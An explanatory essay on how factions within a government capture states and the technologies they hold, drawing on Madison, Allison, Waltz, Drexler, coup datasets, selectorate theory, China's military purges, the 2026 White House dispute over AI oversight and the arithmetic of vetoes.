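# Factions within a government and the risk from a state that controls a powerful technology

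## Factions in government and the argument about who controls a technology

States hold some of the most destructive technologies, above all nuclear weapons, and fund much of the research that leads to new ones. People who discuss the danger usually ask which countries have a technology and how those countries will treat one another. One can also ask which people and offices within a country decide how it will use the technology, and what changes when other people take their place. The ideas needed for this second approach come largely from political science, and the oldest dates from the debate over the American constitution.

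### State, government, faction and capture

A state is the lasting organisation that makes and enforces law in a territory, including its army, police, courts, tax offices and property. A government is the set of people and bodies that direct the state at a given time. The state outlasts any one government, so new ministers after an election, or a junta after a coup, take over the barracks, archives and any missiles their predecessors controlled.

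The classic definition of a faction comes from James Madison's *The Federalist 10* (1787), a newspaper essay written to persuade New York to ratify the proposed United States Constitution. Madison defined a faction as a group of citizens, either a majority or a minority, united by a common passion or interest that is opposed to the rights of other citizens or the lasting interests of the community. He thought the causes of faction were incurable. People who are free to think will disagree, and they are also divided by unequal property and by attachment to rival leaders. Abolishing liberty would end faction, but he judged that remedy worse than the disease, so he concluded that only the effects of faction could be controlled.

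Madison worried less about minority factions than majority ones. A minority faction may obstruct the administration and disturb the country, but voters can defeat it, and it cannot carry out its plans through constitutional means as a majority can. Madison thought a large republic would reduce the danger of a majority faction because it contains so many interests that no single one is likely to command a majority, and because people with a dishonest purpose trust one another less as the number whose help they need increases.

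Madison's definition of a faction has to be broadened to fit the control of a weapon or a surveillance system. He was thinking of creditors and debtors, landowners and manufacturers. The groups that compete to direct a modern state's technology are often made up of officials. They include intelligence services, branches of the armed forces, ministries, and a president's relatives and old friends. Madison also counted a group as a faction only if it worked against other people's rights or the common good, which partly settles in advance whether some factions are more dangerous than others. In the broader sense, a faction is a group inside or around a government that acts together for its own aims, which may be admirable. The term then covers both a finance ministry that guards the budget and a ring of officers planning to seize the capital.

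Capture means that a faction gains the power to direct a government, or the part of it that holds a technology, by lawful or unlawful means. It can happen through a coup or an election victory, or when a security service quietly obtains sole charge of a programme. Madison saw the danger in elections, writing that men of "sinister designs" might win votes by intrigue or corruption and then betray the people who had elected them. He was less worried about minority factions because the majority could outvote them. That reassurance is harder to apply to a powerful technology, because a vote does not take away a weapon that a minority already holds.

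### One actor or many

Newspapers report that Moscow has decided something or that Washington wants something, and scholars write in much the same way. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, called this the rational policy model, or Model I. It treats a nation as if it were one person, with one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of what would follow from each. An analyst using the model explains a nation's action by finding the goal that makes it a reasonable choice. For example, the analyst might conclude that the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962 to test American resolve, or to make up for its weakness in long-range weapons.

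Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, accepted that treating a government as a single actor is a productive shorthand, but he objected that it hides the fact that a conglomerate of large organisations and political actors makes policy. He offered two other models. In Model II, organisational process, an apparent national choice is the output of organisations following their standard routines. In Model III, bureaucratic politics, it is the result of bargaining among officials with different ranks, powers and aims, and may be something none of them wanted. He compared watching a government to watching a chess game on a screen that shows only the pieces. A viewer would at first assume that one player was making the moves, but after several games might wonder whether separate organisations were each moving their own pieces by their own procedures, or whether several players were bargaining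 over every move.

A well-known aphorism about Model III is that where you stand depends on where you sit. When the American armed services fought over the B-36 bomber in the late 1940s, nobody was surprised that an admiral called the aircraft a bad gamble and the Secretary of the Air Force praised it.

Allison's more serious examples come from the missile crisis. On 4 October 1962 American intelligence chiefs decided to send a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, over western Cuba, where analysts had begun to suspect missile sites, but the flight that found the missiles did not take place until 14 October. In those ten days, the State Department pressed for less risky means such as drones, while the Air Force and the CIA argued over whose pilots should fly. The Air Force won, and its pilots then had to train on the CIA's aircraft, which had better protection against Soviet anti-aircraft missiles.

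The services also shaped the options President Kennedy had. He and most of his advisers at first favoured an air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force instead drew up a plan for as many as five hundred sorties against storage depots and airports as well as missile sites. When Kennedy asked again about a narrow strike, the general in charge of tactical air forces would promise no more than 90 percent effectiveness. Air Force planners had dismissed that option without studying it closely, because they classed the missiles as mobile. In the second week, after Kennedy had chosen a blockade, civilian experts worked out that moving the missiles would take six days.

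Even the blockade may not have gone as Kennedy ordered. Standard accounts say that he told the Navy to move its line closer to Cuba, to give the Soviet leaders more time to think, and that the Navy gave in. Allison calculated from the position of the first boarding that the line had stayed where the Navy first put it, although he admitted that his reconstruction was partly speculative.

Later scholars have criticized the theory. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the internal logic of all three models and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein found that the 1999 edition of Allison's book failed to explain the crisis and kept some of the original's conceptual faults. These are objections to the models as finished theories, but the argument about who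 controls a technology requires only that the officials below a leader affect what a state does and pursue aims of their own. The quarrel over the U-2 shows that this happens, even in a crisis where everyone involved had strong reasons to cooperate.

### The argument and its arithmetic

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A powerful technology multiplies what the people who direct a state can do, whether they mean good or harm.
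2. The factions that might direct the state differ in what they would do with the technology.
3. Control changes hands, and nobody knows in advance who will have it.
4. The risk of a state's having the technology is therefore a risk spread over all its possible controllers. An estimate based on the present government alone leaves some of it out.

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. Few people would dispute the first for a weapon that can destroy a city, and the third is clearly truer of some countries than of others.

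Written as a formula, the conclusion is

R = Σ qᵢ × hᵢ

where R is the chance of catastrophic misuse over some period, qᵢ is the chance that faction i gains control, and hᵢ is the chance of catastrophic misuse if it does. The symbol Σ means that one multiplies the two numbers for each faction and adds up the results. This is the ordinary rule for averaging over possible cases. It assumes that the list of factions is complete and that exactly one of them has control during the period, so that the values of q add up to 1.

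The numbers in the following example are invented.

| Who gains control | Chance of control (q) | Chance of misuse if in control (h) | q × h |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present leadership or a similar one | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| A more aggressive faction | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| A small extremist faction | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0050 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0068 |

An estimate based only on the present leadership would put the risk at 0.1 percent. Including all the factions that could gain control raises it to 0.68 percent, and about three quarters of that comes from the faction least likely to gain control.

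The example also suggests where precautions would do the most good. Making the present leadership perfectly safe would lower the total only from 0.0068 to 0.0059. Halving the extremists' chance of control, with the difference going to the present leadership, would lower it to about 0.0043. But this result depends heavily on the extremists' chance of control and their chance of misuse, the two figures that are hardest to know. If their chance of misuse were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the total would fall to 0.0023 and their share of it to a little over a fifth. Extremists seldom come to power in states with such weapons, so there is little experience from which to estimate either figure.

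The risk also grows with time, because a technology usually outlasts the government that acquired it. Suppose a faction has a 1 percent chance of capturing the government in any one year. Its chance of doing so at least once in 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. Over a century it is about 63 percent. Cutting the yearly chance to 0.1 percent lowers the 50-year figure to about 5 percent. These calculations assume that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. Real politics doesn't fit those assumptions, since a country may be calm for decades and then go through several crises in a row.

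Another limit of the formula is that the technology itself can change q, since factions have reason to fight over a powerful weapon, and one that holds it may become harder to remove. Allison's work raises a different difficulty, that control is rarely all or nothing. One organisation may have the weapon, another the codes and a third the intelligence on which a decision rests, and their routines could produce a disaster that nobody chose. The formula counts only misuse by a faction in control, so accidents need a separate estimate.

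### States that can do without their people

The engineer K. Eric Drexler gave an early version of the argument in "The Engines of Destruction", a chapter of his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He was concerned with two technologies that did not yet exist, replicating assemblers (molecular machines able to build almost anything, including copies of themselves) and artificial intelligence good enough to do the work of skilled people. Drexler observed that a bomb can only blast things, whereas a government could use these machines to infiltrate, take over and run a territory. Even ruthless police have no use for a nuclear weapon, but they could make great use of tiny listening devices and software to interpret what they pick up.

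Drexler further argued that states have always depended on human labour, because their power rests on what most of their people make, move or grow. A state with replicators would not need that work, and advanced AI could replace its engineers, administrators and even leaders. Such a state could discard any of its people, or in principle all of them, and still prosper.

Drexler argued that what happens when a state no longer needs its people as clerks or taxpayers depends on whom the state exists to serve. If it serves its people, they are released from those duties, and some of the results might be welcome. If the people exist to serve the state, it loses its main reason for keeping them alive. Drexler pointed out that totalitarian states had killed their own citizens by the million even when labour was valuable and mass killing was difficult to organise. He concluded that the world must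 not let an oppressive state take the lead in these technologies.

A cruel ruler who depends on workers and soldiers has a selfish reason to keep most of them alive, which limits the damage. Machines that replace them would raise h for the worst factions while leaving it much the same for the best, so the gap between factions would grow and it would matter more who won. The chapter is a forecast and offers no measurements. Replicating assemblers remain hypothetical, so only the part of the argument about AI replacing staff has a present-day counterpart.

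### The structural objection

One reply is that people in power have less freedom than the second premise supposes. Drexler made this point himself in the same chapter. He compared a state to a dog, which is more than a heap of cells because its structure governs what the cells do. Heads of democratic governments complain of how little they can get done. The apparatus of a totalitarian state binds the rulers as well as the ruled, and even kings had to behave in certain ways to stay kings. On this view, a new faction at the top changes less than it hopes to, and the important choice is between kinds of institution. Drexler warned readers not to confuse a state that has a human face with one that has humane institutions. His position is therefore mixed, because he gave great weight to the type of state and rather little to the particular people running it.

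Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist of international politics, argued that the constraint on a state's conduct comes from outside the state. No government stands above states, so each must provide for its own security, and competition pushes them towards similar conduct however much they differ internally. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), Waltz complained that students of the subject had typically inferred outcomes from the attributes of the actors. Marxists and liberals alike had traced war and peace to the internal qualities of states. He thought such theories could not explain why "similarity of outcomes prevails despite changes in the agents that produce them", a line that John Ruggie quoted in *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity* (1983), a review of Waltz's main book.

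In terms of the formula, Waltz claims that h is roughly the same for every faction. Since the values of q add up to 1, R is then roughly equal to h and does not depend on who has control.

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) considered the case that worries people most, a nuclear-armed state with an unstable or fanatical government. He expected unstable governments to start few nuclear weapons programmes, because these take many years and leaders in trouble have to deal with immediate problems. He also thought soldiers with political ambitions would prefer to command troops. He accepted that a fierce struggle for power would eventually break out in some nuclear state, but he could not see why any contender would use nuclear weapons, or against whom. If one side in a civil war did fire a warhead, he thought the result would be a national rather than an international tragedy.

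His evidence on individual rulers came from Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya, who were then the favourite examples of men who could not be trusted with a bomb. Both talked wildly but grew cautious when their hold on power was at stake. Amin stopped goading Britain as soon as it seemed that British troops might arrive. Qaddafi accepted the mediation of other Arab leaders after Libya and Egypt exchanged raids and air strikes in July 1977.

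The example of Amin supports less than it first appears to. Waltz mentions in the same passage that Amin slaughtered members of tribes he disliked. Fear restrained him in his dealings with Britain, but nothing comparable protected his own people. Rivalry between states discourages the uses of a technology that other states will punish, but those states often don't punish what a government does at home. This matters little for nuclear weapons, which are hardly any use in governing a country, but a great deal for surveillance or the machines that Drexler described.

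Waltz also allowed for an exception. He wrote that states can stay radical in foreign policy "only if they are overwhelmingly strong", or if their actions do not damage the vital interests of nuclear powers. He was confident that no new nuclear state would be that strong, which was reasonable for the small arsenals he had in mind. But a technology that gave one state a commanding lead over all the others would remove the pressure his argument relies on.

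Other scholars of international politics criticised the theory on its own terms. John Mearsheimer, in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), pointed out that Waltz assumed states often behave foolishly and did not claim to predict what great powers would do. Yet great powers' actions largely determine international outcomes, and it is difficult to see how a theory could predict the outcomes without predicting the actions. Scott Sagan, who debated nuclear weapons with Waltz for years, argued that their spread makes a disaster more likely, through accident, miscalculation or the biases of the organisations in charge. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) called this an unfair fight, since Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. The invented example is similarly lopsided, because one bad enough government out of ten can make the total large even if the other nine are careful.

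The views lead to different predictions. If factions matter as much as the second premise holds, a state should start using a technology differently soon after control passes to a different group, even if its rivals and institutions stay the same. Waltz's theory predicts that a state's conduct will stay steady through coups and successions but change when the balance of power shifts, and that new rulers will become cautious whatever they used to say. Drexler's remarks on institutions imply that new rulers will behave much as their predecessors did until someone rebuilds the institutions they inherited. These predictions need not conflict, because rivalry may determine what a state does abroad while the ruling faction decides what it does at home.

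No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That fits Waltz's theory, but it is weak evidence against the other view. Even with the invented numbers above, in which factions differ enormously, a state would avoid a catastrophe over the period more than 99 times in 100. We can learn more from moments when control of a weapon was in doubt, and from how factions have come to power.

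## How a faction gains control of a government

Some factions take over a whole government, while others take only the office that matters to them. These routes differ in how many people must cooperate and how soon outsiders notice, and both affect whether anyone can stop the faction in time.

### Election, appointment and gradual takeover

Winning an election is the most visible route. A faction needs a nomination and enough votes, and it campaigns in public for months, so rival parties, journalists and election officials can examine it before it takes office. Voters can also remove it later. But people who choose a party because of prices or schools also give it control of the armed forces, the intelligence services and whatever technology these hold.

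A faction that cannot win a majority may still enter government by appointment, which requires only the support of whoever makes the appointment. The Nazi party won about a third of the vote in the German election of November 1932. President Hindenburg could have refused to make Hitler chancellor, but he appointed him in January 1933 after conservative politicians persuaded him that they could control the new government from within. Many legislatures now have to confirm ministers, which exposes those appointments to public scrutiny, but a leader can usually choose personal advisers without anyone's approval.

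Once in office, a leader can remove the limits on their power one at a time. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo called this "executive aggrandizement" in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016). The leader changes the courts, the electoral rules or the media laws through the legislature or a referendum, without openly breaking with the constitution. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party won 53 percent of the vote in 2010, which gave it two thirds of the seats. Within two years it had passed a new constitution, redrawn the electoral districts and lowered the retirement age for judges, which forced many senior ones out. This route requires a disciplined majority and several years. Judges, voters and above all legislators from the leader's own party can stop it, most easily at the start. Every step is public, but each has a respectable precedent somewhere, and people who object to a single measure tend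 to sound like they are exaggerating.

Democracies now usually decline through gradual erosion under elected leaders. Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg, in *A third wave of autocratization is here* (2019), found that roughly 70 percent of recent declines happened this way. The share is lower for complete collapses. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, in *How Democracies Fall Apart* (2016), attributed about 40 percent of democratic failures between 2000 and 2010 to elected leaders, about as many as to coups.

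### Self-coups and military coups

In a self-coup, a leader who already holds office takes powers that the law does not grant, often by closing the legislature. President Alberto Fujimori did this in Peru in April 1992 with the army's support. The leader already controls the executive but needs soldiers and police to keep obeying once they no longer have a legal duty to. They can refuse, and a legislature that manages to meet can resist, as South Korea's did in December 2024. A self-coup is obvious once it happens, though there may be little warning. John Chin and Joseph Wright, who collect data on coups, estimate that roughly four in five self-coups succeed. The true rate may be lower, because a failed attempt can be mistaken for an ordinary political dispute and left out of the data.

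Military coup plotters start with less, since they command some troops but not the government. They need the rest of the armed forces to join them or stand aside. Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most officers want above all to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Loyal units, rival services and crowds can change that expectation. Plotters must prepare in secret, but the attempt itself is public. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) found that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020, and that high-ranking officers were the largest group among the leaders.

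Several research groups count coups. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) presents the standard dataset and defines a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting executive. *Coups and regimes* gives totals from a later version of this dataset, up to October 2024. The *Coup d'État Project*, run by the Cline Center at the University of Illinois, covers a wider range of events, including 281 conspiracies that never led to an attempt.

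| Count | Period | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, first version | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 49.7% |
| *Coups and regimes*, later version of the same data | 1950–2024 | 491 | 245 | 49.9% |
| Cline Center, without conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 53.6% |

Subtracting the earlier version of the Powell and Thyne data from the later one gives about 34 coup attempts between 2011 and October 2024, of which about 18 succeeded. That is two and a half attempts a year, compared with seven and a half a year before that. Coup attempts have become much rarer, but about the same share succeed. The counts of 34 and 18 are rough because researchers also correct older entries between versions. In August 2026, Powell and Thyne announced that substantial revisions were coming.

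About half of coup attempts succeed, but the share of all plots that succeed is lower, because plotters who expect to fail mostly give up before making an attempt. If the Cline Center's conspiracies are counted as failures, the success rate drops to about 41 percent. *Coups and regimes* reports attempts in about 4 percent of country-years (one country observed for one year), but almost a third of all attempts took place in just eleven countries, led by Bolivia with 23. The average is therefore a poor guide to the risk in any particular state with a dangerous technology.

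The argument about factions also depends on who replaces whom. In *The Varieties of Coups D’état*, Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) complained that no global dataset recorded who the plotters were, what they wanted and how they were related to the ruling regime. Their own dataset, Colpus, separates coups that aim to replace a regime from coups that only replace its leader. When one general pushes aside another from the same junta, the chance of misuse may hardly change. Researchers are still finding cases, and the Cline Center added 47 events to its own list after going through Colpus.

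### Capturing an office, an ear or a policy

A faction that wants to capture a single agency needs to take the top post or change whom the staff report to. The government's leader, a legislature that controls the budget, or officials willing to complain can stop the faction if they notice.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department showed how much one agency can do. It used a little-known export-control directive to make the AI company Anthropic take two models, Mythos and Fable, off the market. It lifted the ban at the end of the month, once Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was satisfied with the company's safety plan. The department's own centre for testing AI models did not play a central role, according to *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, an article by Zhang Yaqi (张雅琦) on a Chinese financial news site.

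Control of that centre may be shifting. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Critics feared the White House might mute findings to suit the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more money. The Associated Press reported no altered findings, but outsiders would struggle to detect any while the centre is not publishing its research.

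A faction needs even less to control what a leader hears. A chief of staff, relative or friend who decides which papers and visitors reach the leader can steer decisions without any formal power to make them. After Woodrow Wilson's stroke in October 1919, his wife Edith and his doctor did this for months, while Congress and most of the cabinet did not know how ill he was. This is the least visible route to power, and only the leader, or rivals with their own access to the leader, can easily end this control.

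Outside interests can also buy policy. *Seize the State, Seize the Day* (2000), a World Bank paper by Joel Hellman, Geraint Jones and Daniel Kaufmann, studied this using a survey of firms in 22 formerly communist countries. It defined state capture as making private payments to officials to shape laws and regulations. Capture differs from ordinary bribery, which gets a firm around existing rules, and from influence, which a firm has without paying, because of its size or its ties to the state. In the countries where capture was common, the firms that practised it grew faster, while the rest of the private sector suffered. The buyer needs money and a willing official, and prosecutors, competitors and the press can interfere. The payments are secret, but the resulting law is public, and sometimes its beneficiaries are obvious.

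### Why small coalitions stay loyal

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, builds a general theory on the fact that every leader depends on other people. The selectorate, of size S, is the people who have a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the group whose support keeps the leader in office. In a simple two-candidate election, S is the number of voters and W is just over half of that. In a one-party state, the selectorate may include millions of party members, while the winning coalition is a few hundred or a few thousand officials and officers.

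Leaders spend money on public goods, which benefit everyone, and on private rewards, which go only to their coalition of W people. A challenger has to assemble a coalition of the same size and win over some of the leader's supporters. The challenger can promise them anything, but once in power will need only W people and can pick them from the whole selectorate of S people. If everyone in the selectorate is equally likely to be picked, a defector's chance of a lasting place in the new coalition is W/S.

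Suppose, with invented figures, that S is 1,000,000 and the leader has $1 billion a year for private rewards. If W is 1,000, each supporter gets $1 million. A supporter who defects trades that sure $1 million for a 0.1 percent chance of the same sum, worth $1,000 on average. If W is 500,001, each supporter gets about $2,000, and a defector trades that for a 50 percent chance of keeping it, worth about $1,000 on average. Defecting therefore loses a member of the small coalition 99.9 percent of the reward on average, but a member of the large coalition only about half.

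Loyalty therefore depends on the ratio of the coalition to the pool it is drawn from. In a junta chosen by 2,000 officers, a coalition of 1,000 is small, but its members still have an even chance of a place under the next leader, so they have less reason to stay loyal to the present one. The example also shows why leaders with large coalitions spend more on public goods, since $2,000 per person buys little loyalty, while the same billion might pay for roads or hospitals that all the supporters use. The theory implies that a ruler with few supporters, drawn from a large pool, can do great harm to everyone else without losing those supporters.

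The main criticism concerns the evidence. The book measured W using much the same information about elections and institutions that scholars use to score democracy, so the two rise and fall together. To separate them, Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues removed the part of the democracy score that W and S could predict and controlled only for the remainder. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone, in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008), showed that this method attributes to W every effect it shares with democracy, much as if democracy had been left out. When they controlled for democracy in the ordinary way, most of the results did not hold up. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues replied with new tests and maintained that much of the theory survived. The reasoning about defectors may still be sound, but the statistics are weak evidence that coalition size, rather than something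 else about democracies, produces the better conduct.

The model also treats supporters as interchangeable. But a general who commands troops near the capital is harder to replace than a provincial official and may be able to remove the leader without waiting for a challenger's offer.

### The purges in China's military leadership

The Chinese Communist Party controls China's armed forces, including its nuclear missiles, through the Central Military Commission. In October 2022 the commission's seven members were Xi Jinping, who also leads the Party, and six generals. By the end of January 2026, five of the six generals had lost their posts or were under investigation.

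Li Shangfu, China's defence minister, stopped appearing in public in August 2023. He lost his posts that October, and the Party later expelled him for corruption. In November 2024 the defence ministry announced that Miao Hua, who ran the Central Military Commission's political department, had been suspended. He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission, stopped appearing in public in March 2025, and that October the ministry announced that the Party had expelled him, Miao and seven other senior officers. On 24 January 2026 the ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. That left Xi Jinping and Zhang Shengmin, the general in charge of military discipline, as the only commission members who had not been expelled or placed under investigation.

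These removals and the official charges are public, but the reasons behind them are not. The military's newspaper accused Zhang Youxia and Liu of damaging the system that gives the chairman final authority, which suggests a political quarrel as well as corruption. The *Wall Street Journal* reported an allegation, made in a closed briefing, that Zhang had passed nuclear secrets to the United States, but Beijing has not confirmed it. Stories of a failed coup and a gunfight in the capital spread online without any evidence that outsiders could check.

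Selectorate theory explains part of this. A leader with a large pool of ambitious officers can easily replace supporters, which gives those who remain more reason to show loyalty. The theory does not show whether Xi acted from strength or from fear, because either might lead a ruler to dismiss the same generals. The purges probably reduced the chance that a rival military faction would take control. They also left fewer senior officers who could argue with Xi about the use of force.

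### The 2026 dispute in the White House over AI

A dispute over AI within the US administration illustrates the quieter ways a faction can gain control. It began in the spring of 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos, a model so capable at hacking that the company restricted its release. A senior official called the model a "red flashing light", according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by the *Hindustan Times*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared that AI-assisted attacks would disrupt the banks. He favoured more government scrutiny, as did White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross.

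Officials spent months on an executive order, and *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) described a leaked draft of it. Under the draft, developers could choose to let the government test a powerful model for up to 90 days before they released it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency would lead in deciding which models were powerful enough, and the Treasury would run a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. The draft expressly ruled out any compulsory licence.

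President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was to start, when some guests were already in the air. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as the president's AI adviser in March but still co-chaired an advisory council, had telephoned Trump that morning. The call surprised Wiles and Bessent. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Trump said that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to hinder the American lead over China.

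Sacks objected that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice, slow American companies and let China overtake them. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the order was worth having, but took seriously the objections that officials who choose the "trusted partners" can favour some firms over others and that the testing centre might not cope with the number of new models. They also argued that without an order the government would still get access to models, but through private arrangements with no settled rules.

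On 2 June Trump signed a shorter version, which Wiles and Bessent had urged him to sign. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, identifies two notable changes: the period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the Commerce Secretary was added to the officials to be consulted. Review remained voluntary, and the signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, still ruled out licensing. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes two critics with opposing objections. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute saw it as a way for officials to gain control over how companies develop AI.

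Money may have played a part in the outcome, but it does not fully explain it. Some officials privately looked into whether Sacks could profit from blocking regulation, since ethics rules had required his firm to sell only some of its AI holdings. Technology companies and their executives have also given heavily to Trump's causes, but donors were on both sides. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million, yet Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated support for the review system. In the World Bank's terms, this looks more like influence than capture, because nobody has shown that a payment bought the decision.

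The same lobbying worked again in late summer. Demis Hassabis of Google had proposed an industry-funded body to set standards, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told Trump that it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Trump did not agree to it. On 14 September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for more safeguards, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", a safeguard that would last only while such a president was in office. Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* reported that he also pointed to the government's existing criminal and regulatory powers over AI companies. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted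 this as his third such rebuff in three days.

Later that month Trump brokered a voluntary accord under which outside auditors assess the safety of the companies' models. In October he set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Both camps have seats on it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Bessent and Vice President JD Vance among the members. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) counts Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and one of the group's leaders, among those wary of regulation. At its first meeting, on 15 October, the group assigned the study of AI's risks to Sacks, Clayton announced, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task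 Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

The supporters of oversight then lost their best-placed ally. After the Republicans lost the midterm elections, Trump replaced Wiles with Stephen Miller from 9 November, according to Whisnant's *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles* (2026). Miller at first had to stay out of AI matters because his wife worked for Musk's SpaceX. She has since left and sold her shares, and Hindustan Times' *Stephen Miller cleared to join all White House policy discussions* reported that the restriction had ended. Miller also changed who manages the president's schedule and set out a regular process for policy advice, according to Hindustan Times' *Chief of Staff Stephen Miller reshapes White House hierarchy*. If officials follow that process, the people who run it may gain influence, and it may become harder to sway policy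 with a single telephone call.

Bessent nevertheless prevailed in the next dispute, over whether Chinese firms could rent advanced American chips in data centres abroad. He wanted to stop them, while Lutnick, whose department writes the rules on chip exports, preferred a lighter approach. Asked about the split, Trump said that there were "two different views" and that neither was wrong. The tougher rule came out just before the two men left with him for Asia (Los Angeles Times, *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*, 2026). The Commerce Department issued the rule but stated in the text that it had acted on the orders of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Prensa Libre's *La crisis de Nvidia pone al descubierto la creciente división* quoted a former official who took this as a sign that others had pushed the department into acting.

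Much of this story comes from unnamed officials, who may have their own reasons for telling it. In The Straits Times' *‘Under the bus’*, a White House spokesman denied disunity and said all agencies were in lockstep with the president. But the cancelled ceremony, the two versions of the order and Trump's remarks are public, and they show that he stopped a policy and then approved most of it twelve days later. The effect on the policy was modest, because both versions let the companies decide whether to take part.

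As of early December, the companies still largely regulate themselves, but they now have deadlines. On 3 December the task force met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to aim for a board committee to review its compliance by 31 January 2027. The task force has 120 days from its first meeting, or until about mid-February.

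## How many people must agree: the arithmetic of vetoes

A faction that captures one office may or may not need other people's consent to use a technology. Suppose a president, a parliamentary committee and a court share control of a surveillance system. If all three must approve each search, any one of them can prevent an abuse. But if each can search with its own login, a faction needs to capture only one of them to abuse the system. People call both arrangements divided power, but the first reduces the risk of abuse and the second increases it.

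### Vetoes and separate access

In the first arrangement, each body holds a veto, so it can stop a use of the technology but cannot order one alone. In the second, each has separate access and can use the technology without the others' consent.

Let p be the chance that a body is in dangerous hands, meaning that the people running it would misuse the technology if they could. Let n be the number of bodies, and assume for now that they go bad independently. If every body holds a veto, misuse requires all n to be in dangerous hands at once, which has probability pⁿ. If each body can use the technology alone, misuse requires only one to be in dangerous hands. The chance that all of them are safe is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of misuse is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

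If p is 0.1, a single body carries a risk of 0.1. With three bodies, the risk is 0.001 if each has a veto and 0.271 if each has separate access. With five, the figures are 0.00001 and 0.41. Adding bodies can therefore make an arrangement much safer if they get vetoes, or much more dangerous if they get separate access.

Under an intermediate rule, where any two of three bodies can order a use, the risk is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 0.028. More generally, if any k of n bodies can act together, any n − k + 1 of them can block. Cryptographers can implement such a rule by splitting a secret key into n pieces, any k of which are enough to reconstruct it.

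Economists who study constitutions make a similar distinction. In *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1996), Persson, Roland and Tabellini argued that separating the executive from the legislature prevents abuse only if the two have conflicting interests and both must agree. In *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (1996), they warned that separation can harm voters if it creates a "common pool" problem, in which several bodies draw on the same resource and none has reason to hold back. That problem resembles separate access, as did the position of the Japanese officers who began the seizure of Manchuria in 1931 without their government's approval.

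Real systems often mix the two, and the total risk then depends mostly on the easiest route. Three vetoes on the official use of a weapon give little protection if one service keeps a working copy of its own. If p is 0.1 for each veto holder and for that service, the copy raises the total risk from 0.001 to about 0.1.

### Redundancy and correlated failure

Drexler made a hopeful case for vetoes in *Engines of Creation*. Engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts through redundancy (using more parts than they need) and diversity (making the parts different from one another). He claimed that checks and balances make a government more reliable in the same way, and he illustrated redundancy with the cables of a bridge. The book's web edition notes an error in his figures, but the principle is easy to work out again.

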